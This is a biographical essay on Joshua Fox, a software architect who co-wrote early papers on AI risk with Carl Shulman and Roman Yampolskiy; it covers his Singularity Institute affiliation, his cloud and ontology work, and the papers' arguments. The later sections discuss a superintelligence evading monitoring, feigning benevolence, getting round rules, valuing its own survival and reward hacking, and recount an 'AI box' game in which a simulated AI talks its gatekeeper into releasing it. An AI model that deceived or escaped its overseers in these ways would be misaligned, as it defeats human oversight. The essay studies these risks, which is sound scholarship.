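# Joshua Fox: software architect and Singularity Institute research associate

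## How Joshua Fox came to AI risk and the Singularity Institute

Joshua Fox is a software architect in Israel. While working full time in the software industry, he co-wrote some of the early academic papers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, with Carl Shulman and Roman Yampolskiy. In the early 2010s he was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He has a doctorate from Harvard and a mathematics degree from Brandeis, according to USENIX's speaker biography, *Joshua Fox*. He now advises companies on cloud computing.

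The institute was concerned with machines far more capable than any of its day. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can work across many domains at roughly human level or above. MIRI's *Groundwork for AI Safety Engineering* (2014) counts a machine as an AGI if it can adapt to a very wide range of situations and still consistently achieve its goals. It compares such a machine to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which played to win from any position on the board. An AGI would similarly pursue its goals in any environment, physical or computational. A superintelligence is far better than humans at achieving goals.

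Recursive self-improvement is the proposed route from an AGI to a superintelligence. Once a machine is better than people at designing AI, it can redesign itself or its successors, with each version better at the next redesign. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) used the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the rapid gains in intelligence that might follow.

Whether such a climb would be good for anyone depends on the machine's goals. The institute worried that an AI could be dangerous without being hostile. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* described a machine that displaces human civilization as a side effect, because it has other uses for the carbon, oxygen and physical space that people need to live. The institute used the term "Friendly AI" for AI whose goals are, and stay, good for humanity. Good goals might not last, because a system that rewrites itself could also rewrite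 its goals or damage them by accident.

### The institute from 2000 to 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. They intended to build an AI themselves, and until 2006 the institute stated on its tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' chronology of the organization, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2001 the institute started work on a programming language for this project, called Flare, which it canceled two years later. During the same period Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, a view close to the title of the first paper Fox published on the subject.

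The institute changed the wording of its mission several times after that. By 2013 its purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and building such an intelligence had become something it would do "as necessary".

Much of the institute's work in between was recruiting. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. In 2006 it launched the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology that was drawing about 1,000 people by 2011. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website about reasoning well. In *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute*, Michael Anissimov (2011) reported that the institute had seven staff, including himself, roughly $500,000 in the bank, and a yearly payroll of about $350,000. Luke Muehlhauser had just become executive director, seven months after arriving as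 an intern.

### "The Singularity Wars"

Fox came across the institute's website by chance in 2005, a year before the first Summit and four years before LessWrong, according to his LessWrong post *The Singularity Wars* (Fox 2013) and his replies to comments on it. He did nothing public about his discovery for some time. The earliest dated items on his page, *AI Risk*, are a talk to a student transhumanist club at Bar-Ilan University and the conference paper he wrote with Shulman, both from October 2010.

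Fox had also been critical of the institute's strategy and administration since first encountering it, but in the 2013 post he wrote that many of the problems had recently been remedied. He did not list them, and one can only guess at the administrative ones. They may include the theft of about $119,000 by two former employees in 2009, or poor communication with supporters. When Muehlhauser took over, he conceded in MIRI's *Progress Report, December 2011* that the institute had done a poor job of telling supporters what it was doing. He introduced monthly reports, and the institute began repairing its bookkeeping.

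In the post, Fox wrote that the Summit had always been off-topic, since speakers talked about whatever technology interested them and even the institute's own people tended to stray from the intelligence explosion. He thought the same of the years that Yudkowsky and others had put into LessWrong and teaching rationality. This work had been a very good way to bring in clever, committed people, he wrote, but as a strategy for protecting humanity from AI it was "a distraction". He congratulated the institute for having split this work off into a separate organization, the Center for Applied Rationality.

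Muehlhauser answered in the comments that the emphasis on rationality was deliberate. He said that writing about advanced technology had not turned up enough people who could think sensibly about the future, so Yudkowsky had set out to create them first and then returned to AI. Fox replied that his skepticism came partly from his own experience. A website had been enough to make him take the problem seriously, without a course in rationality, and he had assumed that others would respond the same way. Muehlhauser agreed that several useful people, including Fox, had arrived that way, "but not enough of them". Fox conceded the point about recruitment.

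The dates support Muehlhauser here. In 2003, two years before Fox arrived, Yudkowsky wrote that he hoped a book on rationality would attract the programmers he needed. But the institute had already reached Fox's practical conclusion. Its August 2011 strategic plan called for moving rationality training to another organization so that the institute could concentrate on Friendly AI research. That decision was about eighteen months old when Fox applauded it, and nothing suggests that his criticism caused it.

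The title of the post is a joke about a fight that never happened. From 2008 the Bay Area had both a Singularity Institute and a Singularity University, and outsiders mixed them up. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, was the driving force behind the university and had helped to launch the Summit. But the two organizations shared little except the word "Singularity", which Yudkowsky used for the intelligence explosion and Kurzweil used for accelerating technological change, leading around the 2040s to a human condition altered beyond recognition. Fox thought the university did not really work on either, because it mostly taught people about next-generation technology. He wrote that if the word had come to mean that, it was time to stop using it.

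In December 2012, Singularity University announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit from the Singularity Institute. The institute told supporters that the deal required it to change its name, to reduce confusion between the brands, but that it would still co-produce the conference in some later years. It became MIRI on January 30, 2013. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI research team, and MIRI stressed to donors in its *January 2013 Newsletter* that none of this fund would cover daily operations.

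This was a change of direction for an organization that had, by its own account, spent twelve years mainly on building a movement. It was also giving up the Summit, which had brought in over $300,000 in 2011, a third from ticket sales and the rest from donations made at or soon after the event. Even so, Fox was delighted that two groups with a claim to the same word had settled the matter with a payment. He credited the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain freely over a right will tend to pass it to whoever values it most. Fox also liked the new name. His one reservation was that "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" could describe any AI laboratory, including one rushing to build intelligent machines.

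Some of the post needed correcting, and Muehlhauser supplied most of the corrections:

- Fox had put Kurzweil on the institute's board from 2007 to 2010, relying on Wikipedia and a vague memory of the list of members. Muehlhauser had read the board minutes, though he was not there at the time. He reported that Kurzweil had attended one meeting at most and, because of a miscommunication, had not known for most of that period that he was a member. Fox edited the text.
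- Muehlhauser expected the university to reject the claim that its activities had little to do with the Singularity, since it aimed to help people contribute to accelerating change. Fox agreed that it would, but answered that Kurzweil also wrote of a future point at which change becomes blindingly fast, and that the university dealt only with the slow stage before it.
- Fox had written as though the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was up and running. Muehlhauser pointed out that it dated from mid-2012 and still had no funding. Fox had taken the press coverage for progress.

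The main story still agrees with the institute's own announcements, but the post is best read as an account by a well-placed sympathizer, written partly from memory.

### What a research associate was

By then Fox was a research associate, an outside contributor who had the institute's name on their papers and kept their own job. Anissimov described the associates as unpaid. The institute might cover an associate's travel to a conference to present relevant work, but it did not pay anyone in the program enough to do research full time.

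Unlike research associates, research fellows were employees. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* announced two new full-time fellows: Alex Altair in Berkeley, who was trying to make the study of Friendly AI more mathematically rigorous, and Kaj Sotala in Helsinki, who was writing papers on AI risk strategy. The previous year's strategic plan called for inviting four to eight more associates if fundraising stayed level, but hiring two more full-time researchers if it grew by $500,000.

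The people who took up the offer had varied backgrounds. Daniel Dewey was an associate by the end of 2011. MIRI's *Progress Report, January 2012* added Paul Christiano, Tyrrell McAllister, János Kramár and Mihály Bárász, who, like Fox, worked in the industry, at Google in Switzerland. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student in Vienna, Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford mathematics graduate, and Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin, joined in December 2012. Several of the associates worked on the mathematics of Friendly AI, and Christiano, Herreshoff and Bárász spent a week in Berkeley in November 2012 working on one such problem with Yudkowsky. Fox instead contributed conceptual papers and public lectures.

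In September 2012 the institute thanked Fox by name, along with seven others, for recent research. It also reported that its fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than in all previous years combined. The bar was low, since the total for 2000 to 2011 was five. Eight were on the list for 2012, two of them by Yampolskiy and Fox, but academic publishing is slow and several slipped into 2013. Muehlhauser's revised list for 2012 had four papers under the associates:

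| Author | Paper | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy and Fox | *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* | *Topoi*, a philosophy journal |
| Dewey | *A Representation Theorem for Decisions About Causal Models* | AGI-12 conference |
| Hibbard | *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* | AGI-12 conference |
| Hibbard | *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* | AGI-12 conference |

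The salaried fellows also had four, so the unpaid associates matched them on this measure. Both totals are a little high, though. The institute announced Hibbard as an associate in the same newsletter that reported a prize for one of his two papers, and Sotala, who worked on three of the fellows' four, became a fellow only late in the year.

The exact dates of Fox's affiliation are undocumented. He was a research associate by the summer of 2012. The journal published *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) online on August 24 of that year, and the title page of the version that Yampolskiy and Fox circulated while it was forthcoming lists him as "Singularity Institute Research Associate". He was not among the associates announced that January or that December, but those announcements are an imperfect guide, since Bárász appears as a new associate in both. It is also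 unclear when the affiliation ended. In February 2013 Fox prefaced "The Singularity Wars" with a note that the opinions in it were strictly his own, but the note doesn't show whether he was still an associate.

### Carl Shulman and Roman Yampolskiy

Carl Shulman had also come across the institute by 2005. That August he played the human gatekeeper in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, and Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded Shulman to let him out. By February 2011, four months after the conference paper with Fox, Shulman was on the staff. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2011), he and his colleague Anna Salamon were responsible for getting the institute's ideas into academic venues, wherever they might fit, partly to raise its prestige. The paper with Fox, presented at a European philosophy conference, fits that description well. Over the next two years he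 wrote with Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, on how hard AI is to create and on arms races to build it. He also spent two weeks working at the Oxford institute in February 2012, according to MIRI's *Progress Report, February 2012*, and published four articles that month on choosing an ethical career.

Roman Yampolskiy, the academic of the pair, was at the University of Louisville when he wrote his two papers with Fox. He had earlier been a visiting fellow of the institute, and Fox supplied the link to it. Yampolskiy stayed at Louisville and kept working on the subject, but he became more pessimistic. In 2012 he and Fox challenged scientists to build systems that would provably keep human-friendly values. Yampolskiy (2022) argued in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

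## His work as a software architect and cloud consultant

Fox moved into software from mathematics and ancient languages. He graduated summa cum laude from Brandeis, according to The Org, a website that publishes company organization charts. His Harvard doctorate was in Semitic philology, the historical study of the language family that includes Hebrew, Arabic and Akkadian. In *Philology*, Fox dates his dissertation to 1996 and the book based on it, *Semitic Noun Patterns*, to 2003.

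Words in Semitic languages usually combine a root of three consonants with a pattern of vowels. The Arabic root k-t-b has to do with writing, and different patterns turn it into *kitāb* ("book") and *kātib* ("writer"). Fox studied the patterns that add no prefix or suffix to the root, comparing them across six languages to reconstruct the system in Proto-Semitic, their lost common ancestor. The Harvard Museum of the Ancient Near East describes his book as the first complete study of its subject since Jacob Barth's, more than a century earlier.

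Fox quotes from four reviews on his page about *Semitic Noun Patterns*. The warmest is by Dennis Pardee, who wrote in 2008 that if comparative Semitics had a Nobel Prize, this book would put Fox in the running. Pardee also thought that it completely superseded Barth. That is a little generous, since Barth also covered patterns with prefixes and suffixes, which Fox left out. Another reviewer, Holger Gzella, called the dissertation "fine" but complained that Fox never defended the omission.

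Fox was working in software by the time the book appeared. According to DevOpsDays, a conference series at which he has spoken, he had spent 20 years as a software architect in Israel before his present job. That would put the start around 1999, the year of his last philological publication before the book. His early articles were for Java programmers, and several dealt with programs that ran across many machines. In one, which he includes in his own list of articles and talks, he discussed a machine that holds data for other machines and must detect when they have crashed so that it can free the memory. He explained why the check built into internet connections was impractical for this and how to write a substitute.

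Fox's own pages name some of his employers but give few dates. The Org has the most complete job history, and Clarity, a site where people book calls with experts, has a shorter one that he wrote himself.

| Employer | Position | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Unicorn | Chief Architect, or Senior Software Architect | The first title is from Clarity, the second from The Org. Fox was there by November 2002. |
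| Mercury | Principal Architect | Clarity and The Org |
| IBM | Development Manager | The title is from The Org. Fox's own list names the product. |
| Twiggle | Designer of cloud systems for retail search | The Org only |
| Freightos | Principal Software Architect and Director | The titles are from The Org. Fox wrote an article about the work. |
| DoiT International | Senior Cloud Architect II | The title is from DoiT. The 2019 start is from The Org only. |

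The table may be incomplete. A colleague who recommended Fox on Clarity had worked with him at IBM and at RightJoin, a company that The Org leaves out.

### Unicorn and the semantic hub

Unicorn sold software to large companies whose databases were inconsistent with one another. *Information Quality through Semantic Models* (Fox, 2002), a set of slides for a conference in Pittsburgh, gives an example with two customer databases. Both had a column called "AvSales", but it meant yearly sales in one and monthly sales in the other. "Name" was a first name in one and a full name in the other. Copying the columns straight across would make the sales figures wrong by a factor of twelve, without any warning.

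Some of the meaning existed only in program code, not in the databases. In another of Fox's examples, a program marks a customer as "platinum" once sales pass 200,000.

Unicorn's answer was an ontology, which in software is a formal model of what business data means. Fox called the result a "semantic hub", and it worked in three steps:

1. People who know the business build the ontology. It has classes (such as "customer"), properties (such as a customer's phone number) and rules that relate the properties, for instance that a full name is a first name plus a last name.
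2. Someone maps each database to the ontology, column by column. One "AvSales" column goes to yearly sales and the other to monthly sales.
3. The software writes the translation between any two databases. For each column it has to fill, it looks for a column in the other database with the same meaning. If there isn't one, it looks for a column that a rule connects to the one it needs, and so it would fill in monthly sales by dividing yearly sales by 12.

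A shared ontology was attractive because it kept the number of mappings small. Connecting every data format directly to every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings for *n* formats, while a shared ontology takes only one per format. In *Applying the Semantic Web Vision to Enterprise Data Management*, Fox's colleague Zvi Schreiber calculated that a hundred formats would need nearly 5,000 mappings in pairs, or 100 through an ontology.

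Computer scientists write O(n²) for work that grows with the square of the number of formats, and O(n) for work that grows in proportion to it. In an article for *eAI Journal*, Fox argued that existing integration products had already reduced the work of connecting applications over a network to O(n), but that translating between their message formats still took O(n²) work. He argued that an ontology could reduce that to O(n) as well.

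The arithmetic is right, but it counts every mapping as equally hard and leaves out the work of building the ontology. With only two formats, the hub needs two mappings where direct translation needs one, and the numbers are equal at three formats. Schreiber's case study, a two-week project at the chipmaker Intel, involved only two databases, so it could not show the saving in labor. According to Schreiber, whose company was selling the product, the queries that Unicorn's software generated found every discrepancy between the databases, which is some evidence that the translations were accurate.

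Jos de Bruijn's *Semantic Integration of Disparate Data Sources in the COG Project* describes using Unicorn's tool to join five main sources of data from Fiat's research center, including three databases and a collection of spreadsheets. Mapping each source to a central ontology would take five mappings, instead of the ten needed to connect every pair, but each mapping was hard work. The databases used Italian terms, and the people doing the mapping did not speak Italian. The staff who used the applications every day did not know how the underlying databases were organized, so the engineers had to go through the applications with them, which de Bruijn called "a tedious job". The engineers also repeatedly had to add properties and rules that the ontology lacked.

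De Bruijn still thought well of the tool. *Unicorn System* (2003), a DAML tutorial page, also praised it as "the most complete and pragmatic" tool of its kind that the page's author had seen. DAML was a US defense research program to make web data machine-readable.

One of the sample rules on Fox's slides, "miles = km * 1.6", has the conversion backwards. In a working system built around a hub, that error would have passed into every translation that used the rule, though someone could have corrected it in one place.

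Fox and Schreiber were among the seven inventors on a patent from this work. The patent, *Run-time architecture for enterprise integration with transformation generation* (Fox, Hellman et al., 2011), describes software for building ontologies and checking them against test cases. The inventors filed the application in January 2005. By the time it was granted in 2011, the patent belonged to IBM, which had bought Unicorn.

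Ontologies of this kind owe much to AI research on how to represent knowledge in a computer, but neither Fox's slides nor Schreiber's paper contains the phrase "artificial intelligence". In the slides, Fox presented ontology as a science that academics had developed for decades, and linked it to Tim Berners-Lee's plan for a "Semantic Web" of data that machines could interpret. Schreiber also presented the work as inspired by the Semantic Web, and described it as a way of managing company data.

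### Redaction at IBM and graph search at Freightos

After Unicorn, Fox worked on integration architecture at Mercury, a software company that HP later bought, and then moved to IBM. There he managed a team in several locations and, in his words, "launched" a product called IBM Optim Data Redaction.

Redaction traditionally meant blacking out words with a pen. Optim Data Redaction found the sensitive parts of a document automatically and could hide different parts from different readers. IDM's *IBM delivers data redaction* gives the example of a loan document in which a loan officer can see the customer's credit scores but an office clerk cannot. A person could also review what the software had picked out. Fox argued in several articles that the software eased a conflict between openness and privacy, because a company could share a document widely without showing everyone all of it.

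IBM announced the product in February 2010 (IT Jungle, 2010), eight months before Fox and Shulman presented their first paper on superintelligence. According to IDM, the product came out of work at IBM Research, so Fox's job was probably to turn existing research into something IBM could sell. IBM later renamed the product InfoSphere Guardium Data Redaction.

Fox's next known job also centered on language processing. According to The Org, he designed cloud systems at Twiggle for a retail search engine that analyzed ordinary language. His own list does not name the company, but it includes an article on retail search. In it, he wrote that online shops returned poor search results because merchants crammed all the information about a product into a long title. He wanted search engines that understood the products themselves.

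Freightos runs an online marketplace for international shipping. A quote may have to combine several legs. The choices naturally form a graph in which places are points and each available shipment is a line with its own price, so finding a good route means searching the graph. Freightos received hundreds of thousands of searches a day and drew on tens of millions of data points from more than 75 freight providers, according to DoiT's *Freightos Scales Global Shipping on GKE*.

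Such a search jumps around the graph unpredictably, so it is fast only if the data is in the computer's memory. Freightos needed to keep 200 gigabytes in memory. Cloud services generally suit programs that run as many small, interchangeable copies, each holding little data. Fox wrote that the usual design assumptions of cloud platforms were "quite the opposite" of what Freightos needed. The company used a Google service called App Engine flexible environment, and Fox gave what he describes as the first talk devoted to it.

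### Advising companies on the cloud

Fox next joined DoiT International, a firm that had Freightos as a customer. DoiT advises companies that rent computing from Google, Amazon or Microsoft instead of owning the machines. A cloud architect like Fox reviews the design of a customer's system, looks for ways to cut the bill and helps find the causes of failures that the customer's engineers cannot explain.

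Fox does not run customers' systems for them. In a talk he has given since 2023, he argues that outsiders shouldn't do this, because costs climb quickly when they take over daily operations. Strict limits on the outsiders' role, as in the service DoiT sells, keep costs down and let the customer's staff build their own skills, with expert help still available for design questions and emergencies.

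Fox's customers often ask how to divide up the cloud resources they rent. A large company may have thousands of virtual machines, databases and other resources, which cloud providers let it sort into groups that Amazon calls accounts and Google calls projects. Fox (2022) set out a method for choosing these groups in *Untangling the Cloud*, an article for the USENIX magazine *;login:*. Putting everything in one group makes it hard to restrict each employee's access to what they need or to see which product is driving up the bill, while creating hundreds of tiny groups makes the boundaries meaningless.

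Fox advised starting from the organization chart and then applying a rule from software design. Things that work together should be in the same group, and the groups should depend on one another as little as possible. Dependencies should never form a circle, because a change to any group in it may then break all the others.

His example was an online retailer. At first its user system, which handles logins and addresses, also holds information about shipping and the warehouse, so a change in the warehouse could force a change in the user system, on which everything else relies. In the repaired version, the user system no longer depends on any of the other systems, though they still depend on it. The website that customers see depends on the systems behind it, but nothing depends on the website, so designers can change it as often as they like.

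Fox wrote Ferent, a tool that measures these dependencies between projects on Google's cloud. It counts the automated accounts from other projects that have permission to act in a given project, on the theory that a change to that project would affect the others. He acknowledged that this misses some connections, such as when two projects use a database in a third and either could break the other by changing the format of the data. He added that anyone who planned carefully from the start would never need the tool.

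More companies seem to use Iris3, which Fox describes as "widely used in production". It automatically attaches labels to resources on Google's cloud so that a company can break down its bill in more detail. It partly remedies the untidiness his article warned about, since a company with well-organized groups can already see what each application costs. His other open-source tools include CloudBlaster, which deletes leftovers from test projects, and ClusterCloner, which copies the setup of a group of machines from one provider's cloud to another's.

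Some of his advice goes against common practice. In a 2024 talk, "No WAFs", he argued that web application firewalls, which filter traffic coming into a website, look like a quick fix but generally make security worse, although companies sometimes need them anyway. Another talk, on restricting which internet domains a program may contact, exists in English, Hebrew and Yiddish.

### The cost and operation of machine learning

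Much of Fox's recent work is about running AI systems. It deals with what a model costs and whether it works reliably for its users, not with alignment or the questions about goals in his papers for the institute.

His talk "Cloud MLOps for Speed and Efficiency" is for startups that have invented an algorithm but then struggle to serve a growing number of customers. MLOps (machine learning operations) is the work of training models, putting them into service and keeping them running. Fox explains which parts of this work a company can hand over to a cloud provider's ready-made services, and when it should. He lists the talk under 2025, with appearances in Bucharest, London and Paris, but DoiT's biography of him dates the Bucharest one to November 2024.

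In talks and articles from 2023, Fox also explained Vizier, a Google service that helps engineers choose settings for training a model, such as how quickly it learns. Because a single trial can be slow and expensive, Vizier uses the results of earlier trials to suggest which settings to try next. It doesn't require any information about how the model works. In a 2021 article, Fox covered companies that run models for many customers on Amazon's cloud and have to prevent customers from accessing each other's models.

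Cost has been his main theme since then. In 2025 he published a method for controlling machine learning costs, with examples from Microsoft's cloud, and in 2026 he presented a version for Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform at a summit in Tel Aviv. That year he also wrote a guide to the many unrelated Google products that now have "Gemini" in their names.

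## What he argued with Carl Shulman and Roman Yampolskiy

Fox wrote three papers with Shulman or Yampolskiy between 2010 and 2012, all about what goals a superintelligence might have. He and Shulman argued that high intelligence alone would not make a machine kind to people. He and Yampolskiy later argued that the human mind is a poor guide to other minds, and that engineers should build machines with safe goals instead of giving them moral rules to follow.

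The papers rely on a distinction between terminal values, which an agent holds for their own sake, and instrumental values, which it holds only as a means to something else. A shopkeeper values honesty instrumentally if they are honest only to keep customers, and they may stop being honest once those customers no longer matter.

### Why intelligence might not bring benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Fox and Shulman considered three reasons why a more intelligent agent might treat people better. It might respond to rewards and punishments, have a lasting disposition to be trustworthy, or value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that none of these was likely to make a highly intelligent AI benevolent unless its designers had deliberately worked toward that. Fox discussed the same three reasons with Yampolskiy in 2012.

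Rewards and punishments only work on an agent that others can affect. Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that an AI far more powerful than people could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would not need anything people could offer in return for good behavior. Laws would not help either, because a state cannot enforce them on an intelligence much stronger than itself.

In his 2010 lecture, Fox illustrated this with how people treat animals, particularly horses. Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, replied that October. His *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) argued that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggested Fox had taken too narrow a view. But animals cannot reward or punish the people who campaign for them, so the movement is better evidence that some people value animals for their own sake, and it is evidence only about humans.

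The economist Robin Hanson raised a more serious objection in 2009, arguing that people should care less about what robots want than about whether they obey the law. While robots are not much more capable than people, both sides gain from trade and need a way to settle disputes. Later, when people have few skills left to offer, they will mainly need robots to respect their property. Hanson thought this could work if the robots used the same law among themselves. He defended the view again in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, noting that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

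Yampolskiy and Fox accepted this for AIs at a roughly human level, at least if their minds were humanlike. They rejected it for superintelligences, for the reasons they had already given about punishment and trade. That is a good answer if one AI is stronger than everyone else combined. But Hanson was describing many robots that need law to protect them from each other, and a robot that helped seize human property might weaken the rules that protect its own. People would then be safe only as long as the robots could not agree on a law that left people out. Yampolskiy and Fox did not discuss that case.

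A trustworthy disposition could do more than the fear of punishment. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1986 that agents benefit from being disposed to keep promises, even when they would gain by breaking them, provided that others can tell. An AI engineered from scratch has an advantage because it can show people its source code. Early AIs, still weak enough to need human cooperation, would have a reason to adopt dispositions that people could check. If people kept checking, the AIs might still have those dispositions once they were strong enough to break their word safely.

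Yampolskiy and Fox answered that an AI would do even better by only appearing benevolent. If machines' ability to deceive people grows faster than their ability to prove their intentions, a benevolent appearance does more harm than good. The approach could still work, but only if people can reliably check a machine's disposition and keep doing so as the machine improves.

The remaining hope is that a superintelligence would simply care about people. Yampolskiy and Fox gave two reasons for doubting this:

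- **Almost any goal is possible.** AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, works with any reward function, and goals that favor human welfare are a tiny part of the space of possible goals. In his lecture, Fox made a similar point about atoms. There are vastly many ways to arrange the atoms in the universe, and humanity can survive in only a narrow set of them.
- **An agent has reason to protect the goals it has.** People sometimes begin by cooperating for their own advantage and come to value other people's welfare in itself, a change that LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a wiki article Fox helped to write, traces to Immanuel Kant. But changing a goal usually makes it less likely that anyone will achieve it. Yampolskiy and Fox borrowed an example from Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky: Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to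 die.

AIXI is a theoretical model that no real computer could run, so it shows only that an agent can in principle be intelligent without having good goals. The argument about protecting goals also has an exception, which Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged. An agent might have a higher-order value that favors changing its goals.

Cannon wrote that people and existing computer programs have competing goals and adjust their behavior to the circumstances, and he doubted that anything less flexible would count as a superintelligence. He also asked whether a machine could succeed at chess, making money or curing cancer if it destroyed the conditions that made those pursuits possible.

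The second objection holds for some goals, since a machine designed to make money presumably needs an economy. But a machine designed to eliminate cancer could do so by leaving nobody alive to have it, and many goals do not involve people at all. A flexible machine that keeps rebalancing its goals could end up with almost any goals, not necessarily benevolent ones. Cannon nevertheless agreed completely with Fox's conclusion that people should carefully engineer benevolence into a superintelligence rather than wait for it to emerge.

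### Could a superintelligence work out what is right?

Steve Petersen, a philosopher, later made a more detailed case for moral machines in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He was answering Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, not Fox and Shulman, but Bostrom's argument was close to theirs. Petersen started from the difficulty of writing down a goal. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometers long, or clips that can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to learn what that goal was.

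Petersen proposed that a machine could learn its goal by using coherence as its standard of correctness. It would adjust its beliefs and aims until they fitted together, much as people do when they work out what they really want. Learning requires some standard, and whatever standard the machine used to judge its goal would seem to be its real goal, but Petersen held that coherence is not itself a goal.

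A coherent plan also has to fit the aims of the machine's future versions. Software can copy or split itself, so the machine would find no sharp line between its future self and a separate agent continuing the same project. Petersen applied the same reasoning to the human designers. They began the project, so the machine would treat their aims as relevant to its own, and their aims are connected to those of other people. He argued that ethical reasoning is plausibly just the process of fitting all these aims together.

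The backward step is the hardest to accept, because a machine could understand exactly what its designers wanted and still have no reason to want it. Petersen also conceded that his argument fails if someone can fully specify a simple goal that needs no learning. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, so even by his estimate, Fox and Shulman were right that nobody should count on it.

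The philosopher Leonard Dung took the same side as Fox and Shulman. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, he defended what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. One objection is that a machine better than people at all other reasoning should be better at moral reasoning too. Dung granted that it might be, and that it might even write excellent ethics papers. But knowing what is right is different from being motivated to do it, and a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no motive to change.

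Another objection comes from theories about the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, if a superintelligence could know them, and if anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it, then it seems the superintelligence would act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the field accepted or leaned toward objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward the link between judgment and motivation.

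Dung replied that the supposed link is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, a philosopher who believes in the link will say that the machine never really made the judgment, but the people will still be dead.

Dung also drew some evidence from existing AI. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Systems can become very good at this even when the reward is badly chosen. Some game-playing programs, for example, move in circles indefinitely because that scores points. This supports Fox and Shulman, though only for fairly narrow skills. Dung left open whether engineers could choose any reward and still train a machine to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. He described most of his argument as negative, meaning it answers objections to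 the thesis without directly establishing it.

Yampolskiy was less cautious in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), where he repeated that superintelligence does not imply benevolence and wrote that Bostrom's thesis directly demonstrates this. But the thesis states much the same view and itself needs supporting arguments. The opposite assumption also persists. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an "unspoken assumption" that better-performing AI will also be safer and more moral.

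### The human mind as a misleading model

In "Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model", a chapter in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, Yampolskiy and Fox argued against expecting a superintelligence to have a humanlike mind. If it had one, people could at least hope for humanlike sympathies. According to MIRI, its researchers and research associates wrote four of the book's 20 chapters.

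They argued from evolution, and repeated the argument in the safety engineering paper. The human brain consists of specialized structures, including those behind moral feeling, that evolved in response to particular environments. A machine has no such history, so it will resemble people only if its makers model it on them. Yampolskiy and Fox therefore preferred to define intelligence without mentioning humans, as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments.

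*High Performance Computing of Possible Minds* treats human minds as a tiny subset of all possible minds and concludes that most possible minds are more intelligent than ours. It reports that Yampolskiy and Fox compared this to the Copernican revolution, which removed the Earth from the center of the universe. Yampolskiy (2014) later took a more formal approach in *The Universe of Minds*, where he equated minds with software, proved that there are infinitely many possible minds, and proposed a new field, "intellectology," to study them.

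We can't learn much about which minds people will build by counting the possible ones. If there are infinitely many, "most" has no clear meaning until someone decides how to weight them, and engineers do not choose designs at random. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which makes them neither copies of a brain nor machines designed without reference to people. The chapter's argument is a good reason not to assume that an AI will share human motives, but we can't use it to predict how alien the AI will be.

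Fox also thought that people should not want machines to behave as humans do. He spoke on "Morality and Super-Optimizers" at the Future of Humanity conference in Jerusalem on October 24, 2011, and he and Yampolskiy later cited the talk for this view. Humans, for example, value their own survival for its own sake. A powerful machine that did the same could be dangerous if its survival conflicted with human well-being.

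### Safety engineering instead of machine ethics

Yampolskiy and Fox's paper for *Topoi* expanded a 2011 conference paper in which Yampolskiy had called machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave morally, "a wrong approach". They complained that most of the literature merely debated whether to program a machine with Kantian, utilitarian, religious or other existing ethics. They argued that no single code would satisfy all of humanity, because people disagree about ethics. The literature also dealt mainly with machines no more intelligent than people.

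Yampolskiy and Fox thought that rules would fail for a superintelligence. The best-known rules are Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. Asimov wrote his stories to have interesting plots, not to make accurate predictions, and the laws fail in each one. No list of rules can cover every situation, and a machine smarter than its makers can find ways around the rules if it wants to. Yampolskiy and Fox also rejected a "Moral Turing Test", in which a machine has to predict how people would answer moral questions. Passing such a test would show that the machine understood morality but not that it cared about it, a point Dung later made about moral reasoning in general.

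A machine therefore has to have the right goals from the start. One good value is not enough, because a machine whose only goal was happiness might wire everyone's brain to a source of constant pleasure. Its goals would have to include the whole range of human values. Yampolskiy and Fox did not explain how to write such goals down, and the moral disagreement they pointed out makes this harder.

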